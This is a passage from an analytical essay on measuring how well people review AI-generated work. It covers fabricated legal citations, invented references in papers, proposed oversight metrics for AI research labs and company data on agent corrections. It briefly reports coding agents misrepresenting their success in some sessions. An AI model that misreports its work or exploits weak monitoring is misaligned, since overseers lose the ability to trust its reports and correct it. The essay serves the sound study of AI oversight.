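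The 37% includes time spent on review as well as rework, and it is not a defect rate. Workday's press release (2026) describes rework as fixing mistakes, rewriting content and double-checking outputs, the last of which is review. An employee who checks every AI draft before sending it will therefore lose more of the saved time than one who forwards drafts unread and leaves colleagues to fix them.

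Both surveys also depend on recalled time. People may remember spending an afternoon repairing a spreadsheet, but to say how much time AI saved, they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Suppose someone spends 1.85 hours fixing AI output and believes that AI saved five hours, a loss of 37% of the time saved. If AI really saved three hours, the loss is 62%, and if it saved seven, the loss is 26%. These surveys are reasonable evidence that people find fixing AI output a nuisance, but I would not use them to track whether review is getting better or worse.

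### Citations to cases that do not exist

Courts leave a better record because judges often write down what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for a man suing an airline cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

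The case is one of many in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. He includes a decision if the court or tribunal explicitly found, or implied, that a party relied on material an AI had made up. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

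The total was 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 712 in December (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The latest count is 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The barrister Matthew Lee counts both suspected and confirmed cases in the UK, so his total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's. It reached 100 in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

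A fabricated citation is unusually good evidence that nobody reviewed the document properly, because simply looking up the citation would almost always have exposed it. Suppose 1,000 draft filings each contain one invented case, lawyers look up the citations in 900 of them, and they catch the invented case 99% of the time. The other 1%, or nine filings, would still reach the court with the error, as would all 100 unchecked filings. About 92% of the errors that reached the court would therefore be in filings whose citations nobody had looked up.

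Now suppose the lawyer cites a real case that doesn't quite support the argument, and checks catch only half of these errors. Then 450 of the checked filings reach the court with the error, and only 18% of the errors that reach the court come from unchecked filings. Most software bugs are more like this second kind of error.

However, this inference applies only to the single filing, not to the legal profession. Ochsner notes that many of the fake citations come from people representing themselves. These litigants may have no colleague to check their work and no subscription to a legal database, so their errors show a lack of review, but not that a firm's review process failed.

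### Is the problem shrinking?

Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. He may well be right, but the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete.

Subtracting the last three figures from 2,334 leaves 1,406 cases up to the end of March. But on 3 April, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the total at only "more than 1,200". If the quarters are based on decision dates, as they seem to be, up to about 200 of those decisions were added to the database later. By late November, there had already been almost eight weeks to add decisions from the third quarter, but another 87 late additions would put its count above the first quarter's.

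The errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that when a real case is cited for something it does not support, searching for the case's name will not reveal the error. Someone has to read the decision to find it. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, Charlotin's count could fall because courts notice a smaller share of the errors that filers miss.

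### Consultants' reports

In 2025, Deloitte Australia corrected a report it had written for the Australian government and refunded part of its fee, after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. The corrected version removed those references and disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI.

As with the court filings, a basic check of the references would have exposed the problem, and both the firm and the government could have done one before publication. The errors were embarrassing enough to lead to a refund, but the refund doesn't show how often such errors happen, because outsiders don't know how many other reports Deloitte wrote with AI or how carefully anyone checked them.

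KPMG made a similar mistake the next year, when it published a report about AI that contained AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*. Many people read large firms' reports, and journalists look for errors in them, but a small consultancy could make the same mistake in a private report and never have to correct it.

### Three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts

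On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

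Three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, were withdrawn within one day. This share does not measure the error rate, mainly because one day is far too short for mathematicians to check hundreds of papers. If they had checked only 50, including the three that were withdrawn, the failure rate among checked papers would have been 6%.

Withdrawals are also a poor measure of the number of errors, because a single sign error led to all three, while an error that OpenAI could repair led to none. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), reports that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. Adding these gives 17 ÷ 722, or 2.4%, but that isn't an error rate either, because some revisions repaired proofs while others stated assumptions more clearly or updated a citation.

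It is also debatable whether anyone had accepted the manuscripts. OpenAI cautioned in its release notes that results without a computer-checked proof might contain errors and that the level of verification varied (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). A company spokesperson described corrections as part of an iterative process. If OpenAI released the manuscripts for review, the withdrawals show that the review worked, but if it expected mathematicians to build on the results immediately, the sign error was an escaped defect.

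### Checking the papers directly

Researchers can look for errors directly instead of relying on corrections. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, most of them preprints, which authors post before journal review.

Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in several scholarly databases. A missing title doesn't prove that AI invented it, because databases have gaps and software misreads reference lists. So they used the share of unmatched references from before AI chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint site for physics, mathematics and computing, and 0.21% on the biology preprint site bioRxiv. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly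 covers social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Most affected papers had only a few fake references, which are easy to miss in a spot check. If one of a paper's 50 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

Zhao and colleagues knew how many invented references there were, so they could estimate how many got past each check. Using data on 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, they estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got through moderation. They then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

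In the terms used for code review, moderation caught about 21% and the journals about 15%. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other reasons. The journal figure covers only preprints that were eventually published, so peer review as a whole caught more than 15% if journals rejected many papers because of fake references. Still, missing 85% is a bad result for a defect that a title search can find, and a count of published corrections would presumably have left out most of these cases.

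Papers by larger teams had lower rates of invented references, possibly because co-authors check each other's work. But people who write alone may use AI more or have less experience, and Zhao and colleagues did find that authors who cited invented works had previously published fewer papers. The study has no record of whether co-authors checked each other's work.

### The missing denominator

No one appears to have published a comparable audit of court filings, so people have tried to turn Charlotin's count into a rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Charlotin also considers the number small: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

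Most of those 40 million lawsuits may have involved no AI. A measure of how well people review AI-assisted filings should include only filings that AI helped to write in its denominator, and nobody knows how many there are. Stanford researchers tried to estimate the number for complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

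The rate of fake citations in AI-assisted complaints depends heavily on how many complaints AI helped with. If a court receives 1,000 complaints and finds fake citations in five, the rate per AI-assisted complaint is 5% when AI helped with 100 of them and about 0.5% when it helped with 980.

The Stanford team narrowed the range by calibrating detectors on filings from Charlotin's database. Their method estimates how many new filings look more like the database filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. It may miss AI drafts that a lawyer has carefully rewritten. These filings are the most likely to have had a thorough review, so leaving them out would make AI-assisted work look more error-prone than it is.

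A rising error count is hard to interpret without a good denominator, such as the number of AI-assisted documents filed. If a court documents 40 fake-citation cases one year and 80 the next, people may have become less careful, or they may be filing twice as many AI-assisted documents with the same care. The use of AI in court filings has clearly grown. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share filed by people without a lawyer rose from a long-run level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, an account of the same research, reports that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text.

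Courts and opposing lawyers are also looking harder for fake citations. Currier, an ethics blogger, quotes a June 2026 ABA Journal article reporting that judges have begun to admonish lawyers for failing to point out fake citations in their opponents' filings. In at least two cases, judges refused to award legal fees or grant relief to lawyers who had kept quiet. Lawyers now have a good reason to report an opponent's fake citations, which will add to the count even if filers are as careful as before.

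A random audit would solve part of this problem. Researchers could draw a few thousand filings from each year, look up every citation and use the years before 2022 as a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did for papers. The result would not depend on whether an opponent or a judge noticed an error, and researchers would not have to guess which filings used AI. They still could not see how much review each filing had received. A law firm could see this for its own work if it recorded, for every document, whether AI helped write it and who looked up the citations.

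## GovAI's proposal to compare defects by level of review

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), suggest that AI companies keep this kind of record for their own AI research and development (R&D). AI R&D means writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results that lead to new AI systems. Companies increasingly use AI for this work, and the team proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far that has gone and whether people can still oversee it.

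For the ninth metric, which Chan and colleagues call "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", the company looks back at finished work and compares how people reviewed it with the defects found later.

### What the company records

The company would track random samples of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs from monitoring a training run (the long computation that produces a model).

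Suppose an agent compares a new training method with an old one across 40 experiments, but leaves out six that crashed. The company's record might look like this:

| What the company records | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Whether a person reviewed the output, and how | One researcher read the summary and looked at the main chart |
| How far AI assisted the review | A second AI model checked the code |
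| The defects | The analysis omitted six failed experiments, so the new method looked more stable than it was |
| When someone found them | 47 days after the review, when the team was already using the new method |
| How severe they were | High, because the team had to repeat two weeks of work |

A random sample includes work that caused no trouble, which gives the company the denominator that Amazon's incident reports and the counts of fake citations lack. But sampling an output doesn't reveal its hidden defects. Chan and colleagues don't ask for a second inspection, so unless the company adds one, people will find the missing experiments only by chance or through later checks. If an expert re-examined even part of the sample, the company would have some idea of how much everyone else had missed.

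### What it reports

The company would then report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find. Chan and colleagues break these figures down by severity in their detailed description, but by level of oversight in their summary table. A company could do both with the same records. The breakdown by severity shows whether defects are becoming more serious, but only the breakdown by level of oversight compares outputs that received different amounts of review.

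The share of work with defects can also be misleading unless the company separates defects by when people found them. Suppose two teams each produce 100 analyses, of which 20 are defective. On the first team, reviewers catch 15 of the defective analyses and colleagues find the other five later. On the second team, reviewers catch five and colleagues find the other 15 later. Both teams have a defect share of 20%, but reviewers catch 75% of the defective analyses on the first team and 25% on the second.

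Time to discovery helps tell these teams apart, but it covers only defects that someone has found. Finding very old bugs, as Mozilla did in Firefox, is a sign of better detection, yet it raises the average time to discovery.

Chan and colleagues interpret more frequent defects as a sign of a growing oversight gap. They say that if the level of oversight has stayed the same, the increase could also mean that oversight demand has grown. Both interpretations depend on people finding the same share of defects as before. The second also depends on the labels for review keeping their meaning. If a "detailed" review took an hour last year and takes 20 minutes now, the company has reduced its oversight, but its records still list the review as "detailed".

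### Time, decisions, staffing and permissions

This is one reason to read the defect figures alongside other metrics. Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' time with software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories, such as writing code or reviewing AI outputs. The company would report the average share of time spent on each. This measures achieved oversight, but not how hard people were concentrating, and the shares may change just because the company's priorities change.

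For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or deploying a model, the company would survey the researchers involved about AI's role and how people oversaw it. AI might have proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged. More AI involvement suggests that more oversight is needed, because mistakes in these decisions can do more damage. The answers about oversight help to measure how much people achieved. Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

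Staffing figures cover the number and seniority of researchers on each team and how widely their performance varies. A smaller staff may have less capacity for oversight and may also do less of it. Headcount is only a rough guide, though, because companies also hire and fire for reasons unrelated to AI, and better tools may let each person oversee more.

The fourth companion metric is a list of actions AI systems may take, with the human approval each requires. If agents may change live code or start training runs without approval, oversight demand is probably higher, unless the agents are much more reliable than people. The list describes policy, which can differ from practice, as it did in Amazon's Kiro incident.

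The table shows which parts of oversight Chan and colleagues think each metric covers. Feasibility is how easily a company could collect the data, and sensitivity is how much sharing them might harm the company.

| Metric | Demand | Capacity | Achieved | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Yes | | Yes | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
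| Researchers' time allocation | | | Yes | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Yes | Low to moderate | High |
| Researcher headcount and performance | | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| AI permission lists | Yes | | | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues say that a rise in both defects and AI involvement in high-stakes decisions could be a significant concern. Even a steady defect rate is less reassuring if researchers halve their review time while agents gain permission to start larger training runs.

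### Why companies may be slow to adopt it

Chan and colleagues say retrospectives would take companies more effort than any other oversight metric they recommend. They suggest starting with time allocation, high-stakes decisions and permission lists, although they rate the decision survey as no more feasible than retrospectives.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. This is fairly easy for code, but two competent researchers may disagree about whether a paper's statistical method is a mistake or a reasonable choice, and people may notice the problem only long after publication. Companies may also need a way, such as Cursor's draft standard, to label the AI-written parts of mixed work.

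Even with good labels, comparing companies would be risky, because one company's "human review" may be a quick glance and another's a detailed audit. Later checks may also catch human errors better than AI errors.

The results could also embarrass the company by exposing poor oversight. To make sharing easier, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. They list AI use in high-stakes decisions as promising for this but leave out retrospectives. Retrospectives seem worth including, since the other four metrics in the table don't record whether the work turned out to be sound.

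Figures shared confidentially could still be inaccurate, because the company collects its own data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might struggle to verify the data, and they propose that independent organisations corroborate the results. For retrospectives, an outside group could choose the random sample and re-examine some of the outputs, so that a company could not improve its score by searching less thoroughly for defects.

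### When careful review looks worse

Breaking defects down by level of review can give the wrong answer even if every entry in the record is correct. Suppose a company makes 1,200 changes. It gives most routine changes a quick review and most risky ones a detailed review, then counts how many are found to have a defect after acceptance.

| | Quick review | Detailed review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 900 | 100 |
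| Routine changes with a later defect | 18 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Risky changes | 20 | 180 |
| Risky changes with a later defect | 4 (20%) | 18 (10%) |
| All changes | 920 | 280 |
| **All changes with a later defect** | **22 (2.4%)** | **19 (6.8%)** |

Detailed review halves the defect rate for both routine and risky changes. When the two types are combined, however, the defect rate is nearly three times as high after detailed review as after quick review, because 64% of the changes reviewed in detail were risky, compared with 2% of those reviewed quickly. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

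A manager who saw only the totals might decide that detailed review was a waste of time. If the company then gave all 1,200 changes a quick review, it could expect 60 later defects instead of 41. If it gave them all a detailed review, it could expect 30.

Dividing the results by severity, as Chan and colleagues suggest in their detailed description, could make the comparison even more misleading. If the defects in risky changes were all severe and those in routine changes were all minor, the rate of severe defects would be 4 ÷ 920, or 0.4%, after quick review and 18 ÷ 280, or 6.4%, after detailed review. Detailed review would look almost 15 times worse. A fair comparison must account for how risky each change was before review, whereas severity describes the damage a defect does.

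Real projects produce similar patterns. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) studied Google's Chrome browser and Qt, a widely used set of software components. In one Chrome release, 18.3% of code folders with fewer than ten reviews had defects after release, compared with 69.8% of those with 36 or more. Chrome required a review for every change, so the heavily reviewed folders were probably the ones that developers changed most, and those changes are a more plausible cause of the defects than the reviews.

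Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis from an earlier study of Qt that had linked review practices to later defects. The importance of the review measures varied between releases and depended on which other variables they included. Models without any review measures fitted the data about as well. They then used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which variables are directly linked, and found that most of the review measures had no direct link to later defects. For example, code with many undiscussed changes also tended to have a history of defects, which was a better predictor of future ones.

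That doesn't show that review is useless, because if nearly every change gets some review, there is little unreviewed code for comparison, and counts of reviews and comments are poor measures of their quality. Other studies have linked review to fewer bugs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites work by Bavota and Russo in which unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. But developers may skip review when they are in a hurry, and hurried code may have more bugs anyway.

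### Comparing changes of similar risk

The simplest remedy is to compare quick and detailed review separately for routine and risky changes. A company that wants a single figure for each level of review can apply both sets of rates to the same mix of work. For the 1,000 routine and 200 risky changes in the example, this gives later-defect rates of 5% for quick review and 2.5% for detailed review, the correct ratio of two to one.

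The company has to classify each change before the review begins. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a serious problem may relabel a routine change as risky, and the risky group will fill up with changes already known to be faulty. The company could base the classification partly on past defects, the size of the code and the number of occasional contributors, which Krutauz and colleagues found were the variables most directly linked to later defects across all the releases they studied. For AI-written work, it could also consider what the change can affect, such as customer data or the training of the next model.

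Small groups make the comparison uncertain, though. Only 20 risky changes in the example received a quick review. With four defects among them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, so the company couldn't be confident that detailed review did better. It might need to combine several months of data, during which the AI tools may change.

Risk labels also never capture every difference in risk. Two database changes may both be labelled risky, but an experienced engineer may suspect a problem with one and send it for detailed review. If engineers' suspicions are usually right, detailed review will keep receiving the worst changes within each risk group and will still look less effective than it is.

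### Assigning review at random

Random assignment avoids this problem because nobody's judgement decides which changes get which review. The company could give every routine change at least its usual quick review and randomly choose half for a detailed one. Cutting risky changes back to a quick review could be irresponsible, so the company could keep the detailed review for all of them and add a second reviewer to a random half. This would test whether extra review helps without giving any change less scrutiny than normal.

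Medicine has tested review procedures this way on a much larger scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These are roughly equivalent to escaped defects, although some may not have been visible at screening.

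The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the first group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists read a scan. Interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure.

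So a lagging indicator can be a good measure of review if researchers assign the review at random and wait long enough. They can also need a lot of cases, since those rates amount to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, from more than 100,000 women.

A software company could detect a difference more easily because its defects are more common, but it would still need about 2,300 routine changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of later defects from 2% to 1%. About 200 risky changes in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10% with the same probability, but it is hardest to justify giving half of the changes less review when they are risky.

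People looking for later defects should treat both groups alike, ideally without knowing which review each change received. A detailed reviewer may also ask the author to add tests or monitoring, which could reveal problems that would stay hidden after a quick review. Random assignment does not remove this difference in detection, because the review itself creates it.

### Does the metric tell anyone when to stop?

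In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that retrospectives arrive late and don't establish when a company should act. They ask what value of such a metric would indicate excessive risk, and find no "crisp gate" in Chan and colleagues' proposal. They propose instead that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research and pause work on it if those people don't understand it well enough.

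Chan and colleagues rightly acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators and that the opportunity to intervene may have narrowed by the time the numbers look bad. In a post summarising the paper, they also acknowledge that "we still need to figure out what to do" as AI R&D approaches full automation.

The missing threshold seems the less serious complaint, because a company can often use the results without one. Suppose detailed review takes an hour longer than quick review in the earlier example. Giving it to the 900 routine changes that had only a quick review would take 900 more hours and prevent about nine defects, or 100 hours per defect. Giving it to the 20 risky ones would take 20 more hours and prevent about two defects, or ten hours per defect. If a typical defect creates 30 hours of work for the company, it should extend detailed review to the risky changes and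 keep quick review for the routine ones.

This reasoning works for ordinary bugs, but it is much less helpful if a defect could lead a company to release a dangerous model, since nobody can sensibly express that harm in hours. A fixed limit on severe defects, such as one per 1,000 changes, might then be better, but companies would sometimes exceed it by chance. A company with a true rate of exactly one per 1,000 would find three or more in about 8% of samples of 1,000 changes, even with perfect detection. A binding limit would also give the company a reason to find fewer defects or to call them less severe.

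Bodkin and colleagues concede that the attention metrics they propose for choosing what to audit also lack a clear threshold, and that their rules for grading the audits are immature. But their audits have a defined consequence for failure, which Chan and colleagues' metrics lack. A company could add a consequence to retrospectives, for example by requiring an outside investigation, instead of an automatic halt, whenever severe later defects rise significantly within the same risk group.

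The delay is harder to fix, and it can cause serious problems in AI R&D. A team can usually roll back a faulty software release within hours, but if a flawed analysis shapes how a company trains its next model, the company may have to retrain it. Bodkin and colleagues also warn that such flaws may not be detectable. By the time a retrospective links the problem to weak review, the company might already be using the model to do more research.

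Faster measures could cover some of that gap. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, suggest that companies plant flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers. Companies would then report the share of flaws that neither their AI monitors nor their human reviewers catch, which they could calculate as soon as the test ended. Airport security officials in the United States test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds.

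Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure how long it takes to deal with a problem. This is the total time from an agent's action to an alert by an AI monitor, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a fix. If a surge of alerts makes this total much longer, human review may be overloaded, and the company and the government could learn this before most of the resulting damage appears. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident with 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff can examine about 50 cases a week. At that rate, the backlog would take about 100 weeks to clear, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

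The response time covers only problems that a monitor has flagged, so it could look good even at a company whose monitors missed nearly everything. The planted flaws would help expose those misses, but Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who suspect a test may look more carefully than usual. The flaws a company plants may also differ from the ones its AI systems produce. Retrospectives are slow, but they cover real defects in ordinary work. A company that used both planted flaws and retrospectives could check whether the kinds of review that catch the most planted flaws also let the fewest real ones through.

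## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about corrections and missed bugs

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their own work AI now does and how often people step in, and Anthropic has also looked back at some bugs that review missed. Few organisations use AI agents as heavily as these two, so any strain on review should show up there early. Neither company appears to have published the comparison of defects by level of review that GovAI proposed.

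### More code and fewer corrections

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

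The 80% is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The true figure may be higher, because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic also says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimates from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce. But the estimate assumes that each line is as good as a line written before 2025, and a measure of review should test that assumption.

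Anthropic's main evidence that the code works is that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often in the middle of a task. It says this rate has fallen steadily for a year, even on the hardest tasks. It doesn't publish the rate, but it does give a related figure, Claude's success rate on open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

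Another Claude model classifies a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked "without requiring corrections". One risk is that it will judge Claude's work too leniently. Anthropic checked for this kind of bias in a different experiment, in which a Claude judge compared a researcher's next step with one that a model suggested. When the researcher's step was already strong, the judge preferred the model's only about 20% of the time. This is mildly reassuring, but choosing between two suggestions is a different task from noticing a hidden bug in finished code.

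The definition of success is a bigger problem than the judge's possible bias. Suppose Claude builds an invoice page that shows the wrong currency. If the engineer asks for a fix, the session doesn't count as a success because it needed a correction. If the engineer never looks at the page, the judge may well count the session as a success. An engineer who stops checking can therefore raise Claude's success rate. The agent's own account of the session won't always reveal the mistake either. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

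Code also has to be clear enough for another engineer to build on. To judge this, Anthropic relies on the opinions of its staff. Many of them believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though Anthropic says they don't all agree.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic now uses Claude to automatically review proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective analysis of bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, the company found that this tool would have stopped about one in three of them from reaching users if it had reviewed every change.

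When an outage makes the news, it is usually hard to tell whether a reviewer could have spotted the bug in advance. Anthropic's result is useful evidence about earlier review because it suggests that a careful enough reader of the code could have spotted about a third of these bugs.

But the analysis doesn't give the catch rate of the earlier reviewers or of the new tool. It included only bugs that reviewers had already missed, so the result is the share of missed bugs that one more reviewer would find. Suppose people had caught 270 of 300 serious bugs. Finding ten of the other 30 would raise the catch rate from 90% to 93%. If people had caught only 70 of 100, finding ten of the other 30 would raise it from 70% to 80%. The analysis also doesn't show whether the tool could replace human reviewers, because the tool might miss many of the bugs they caught.

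Anthropic doesn't say how many bugs it examined. If the tool caught three out of nine, the true share could plausibly be from about 12% to 65%. If it caught 100 out of 300, the range would be about 28% to 39%.

It also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal for a tool that reads so many changes. A reviewer that objected to everything would catch every bug. Suppose the tool reviewed 10,000 past changes, 30 of which caused incidents, and caught ten of those but also objected to 5% of the sound changes. Engineers would have had about 50 false alarms for every bug caught, and would probably have started to ignore the tool's objections. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have had about one false alarm per bug caught, and few would have complained.

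It is also unclear who wrote the faulty code. Anthropic says that Claude is catching mistakes missed by engineers who are "among the best in the world", which suggests that people wrote most of that code. If so, the tool may do worse now that Claude writes most of the code, because Claude could miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. Anthropic could check this by repeating the analysis for recent incidents and separating the results for code written by people from those for code written by Claude.

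Finally, the analysis leaves out bugs that never caused an incident. It would miss a security hole that nobody has exploited, or a flaw in the code Anthropic uses to train and test its models, unless that flaw also disrupted claude.ai. The second omission is more serious for the oversight of AI research.

### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used coding agents from January to July. It reports success and intervention separately, which makes its figures easier to interpret. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one intervention.

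OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents still need a lot of steering. It is also a sign that people were paying attention, at least on long tasks. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the interventions fixed a mistake, and a researcher changing the plan halfway through also counts as an intervention.

The success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 60 tasks out of 100 succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. If all the uncertain tasks had failed, the true rate would be 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in research than in routine coding, and they are the cases where a second look would be most useful.

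### Two ways for corrections to fall

The correction rate may fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because people stop looking for them. The table shows both possibilities with invented numbers, in which each faulty task has one defect and people later find 80% of the defects that escape review.

| Per 100 tasks | A year ago | Now: better work | Now: less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the AI's work | 40 | 20 | 40 |
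| **Corrections before acceptance** | **30** | **15** | **15** |
| Escaped defects | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Escaped defects that people find later | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% | 38% |

Corrections halve both when the work improves and when reviewers pay less attention, but escaped defects halve in the first case and rise to two and a half times the earlier level in the second. A manager who saw only the corrections would think both teams had improved.

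There are other explanations. Staff may be giving Claude different tasks, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can affect its success rates in the short term. People may let an agent finish and fix the result in a new session instead of interrupting it. The automated reviewer might also be sending faulty code back to the agent before an engineer sees it, in which case the code is still being corrected but humans make a smaller share of the corrections.

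Claude's work has probably improved, since AI models became much better at coding over the same year. But employees' attention for reviewing that work has also come under strain. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the company's research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. OpenAI's research organisation reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in mid-August.

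The two companies may count agent time differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, an employee who did nothing but watch agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work at OpenAI's ratio, ten at Anthropic's overall ratio and three at the ratio for Anthropic's researchers.

The volume of code has also kept growing, from about 2,500 merged changes a day at Anthropic in May to more than 30,000 a day in September (Neely, 2026, *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*). At ten minutes each, human review of 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 625 people. Anthropic had already described human code review as a new bottleneck in June, when there was far less code to review.

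Employees have partly adapted by building tools that make their agents' work easier to follow. According to the Korean summary, the share of this and other "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The summary also says that agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, describes the 80% as a share of delays. On either reading, people still delay agents, which is some evidence that they still check the work, but waiting time doesn't measure how closely they read before clicking "approve".

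Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that many users don't read its permission requests closely. By default, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic thinks they pay less attention over time. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because users who reviewed every request carefully would also approve 93% if the other 7% were bad.

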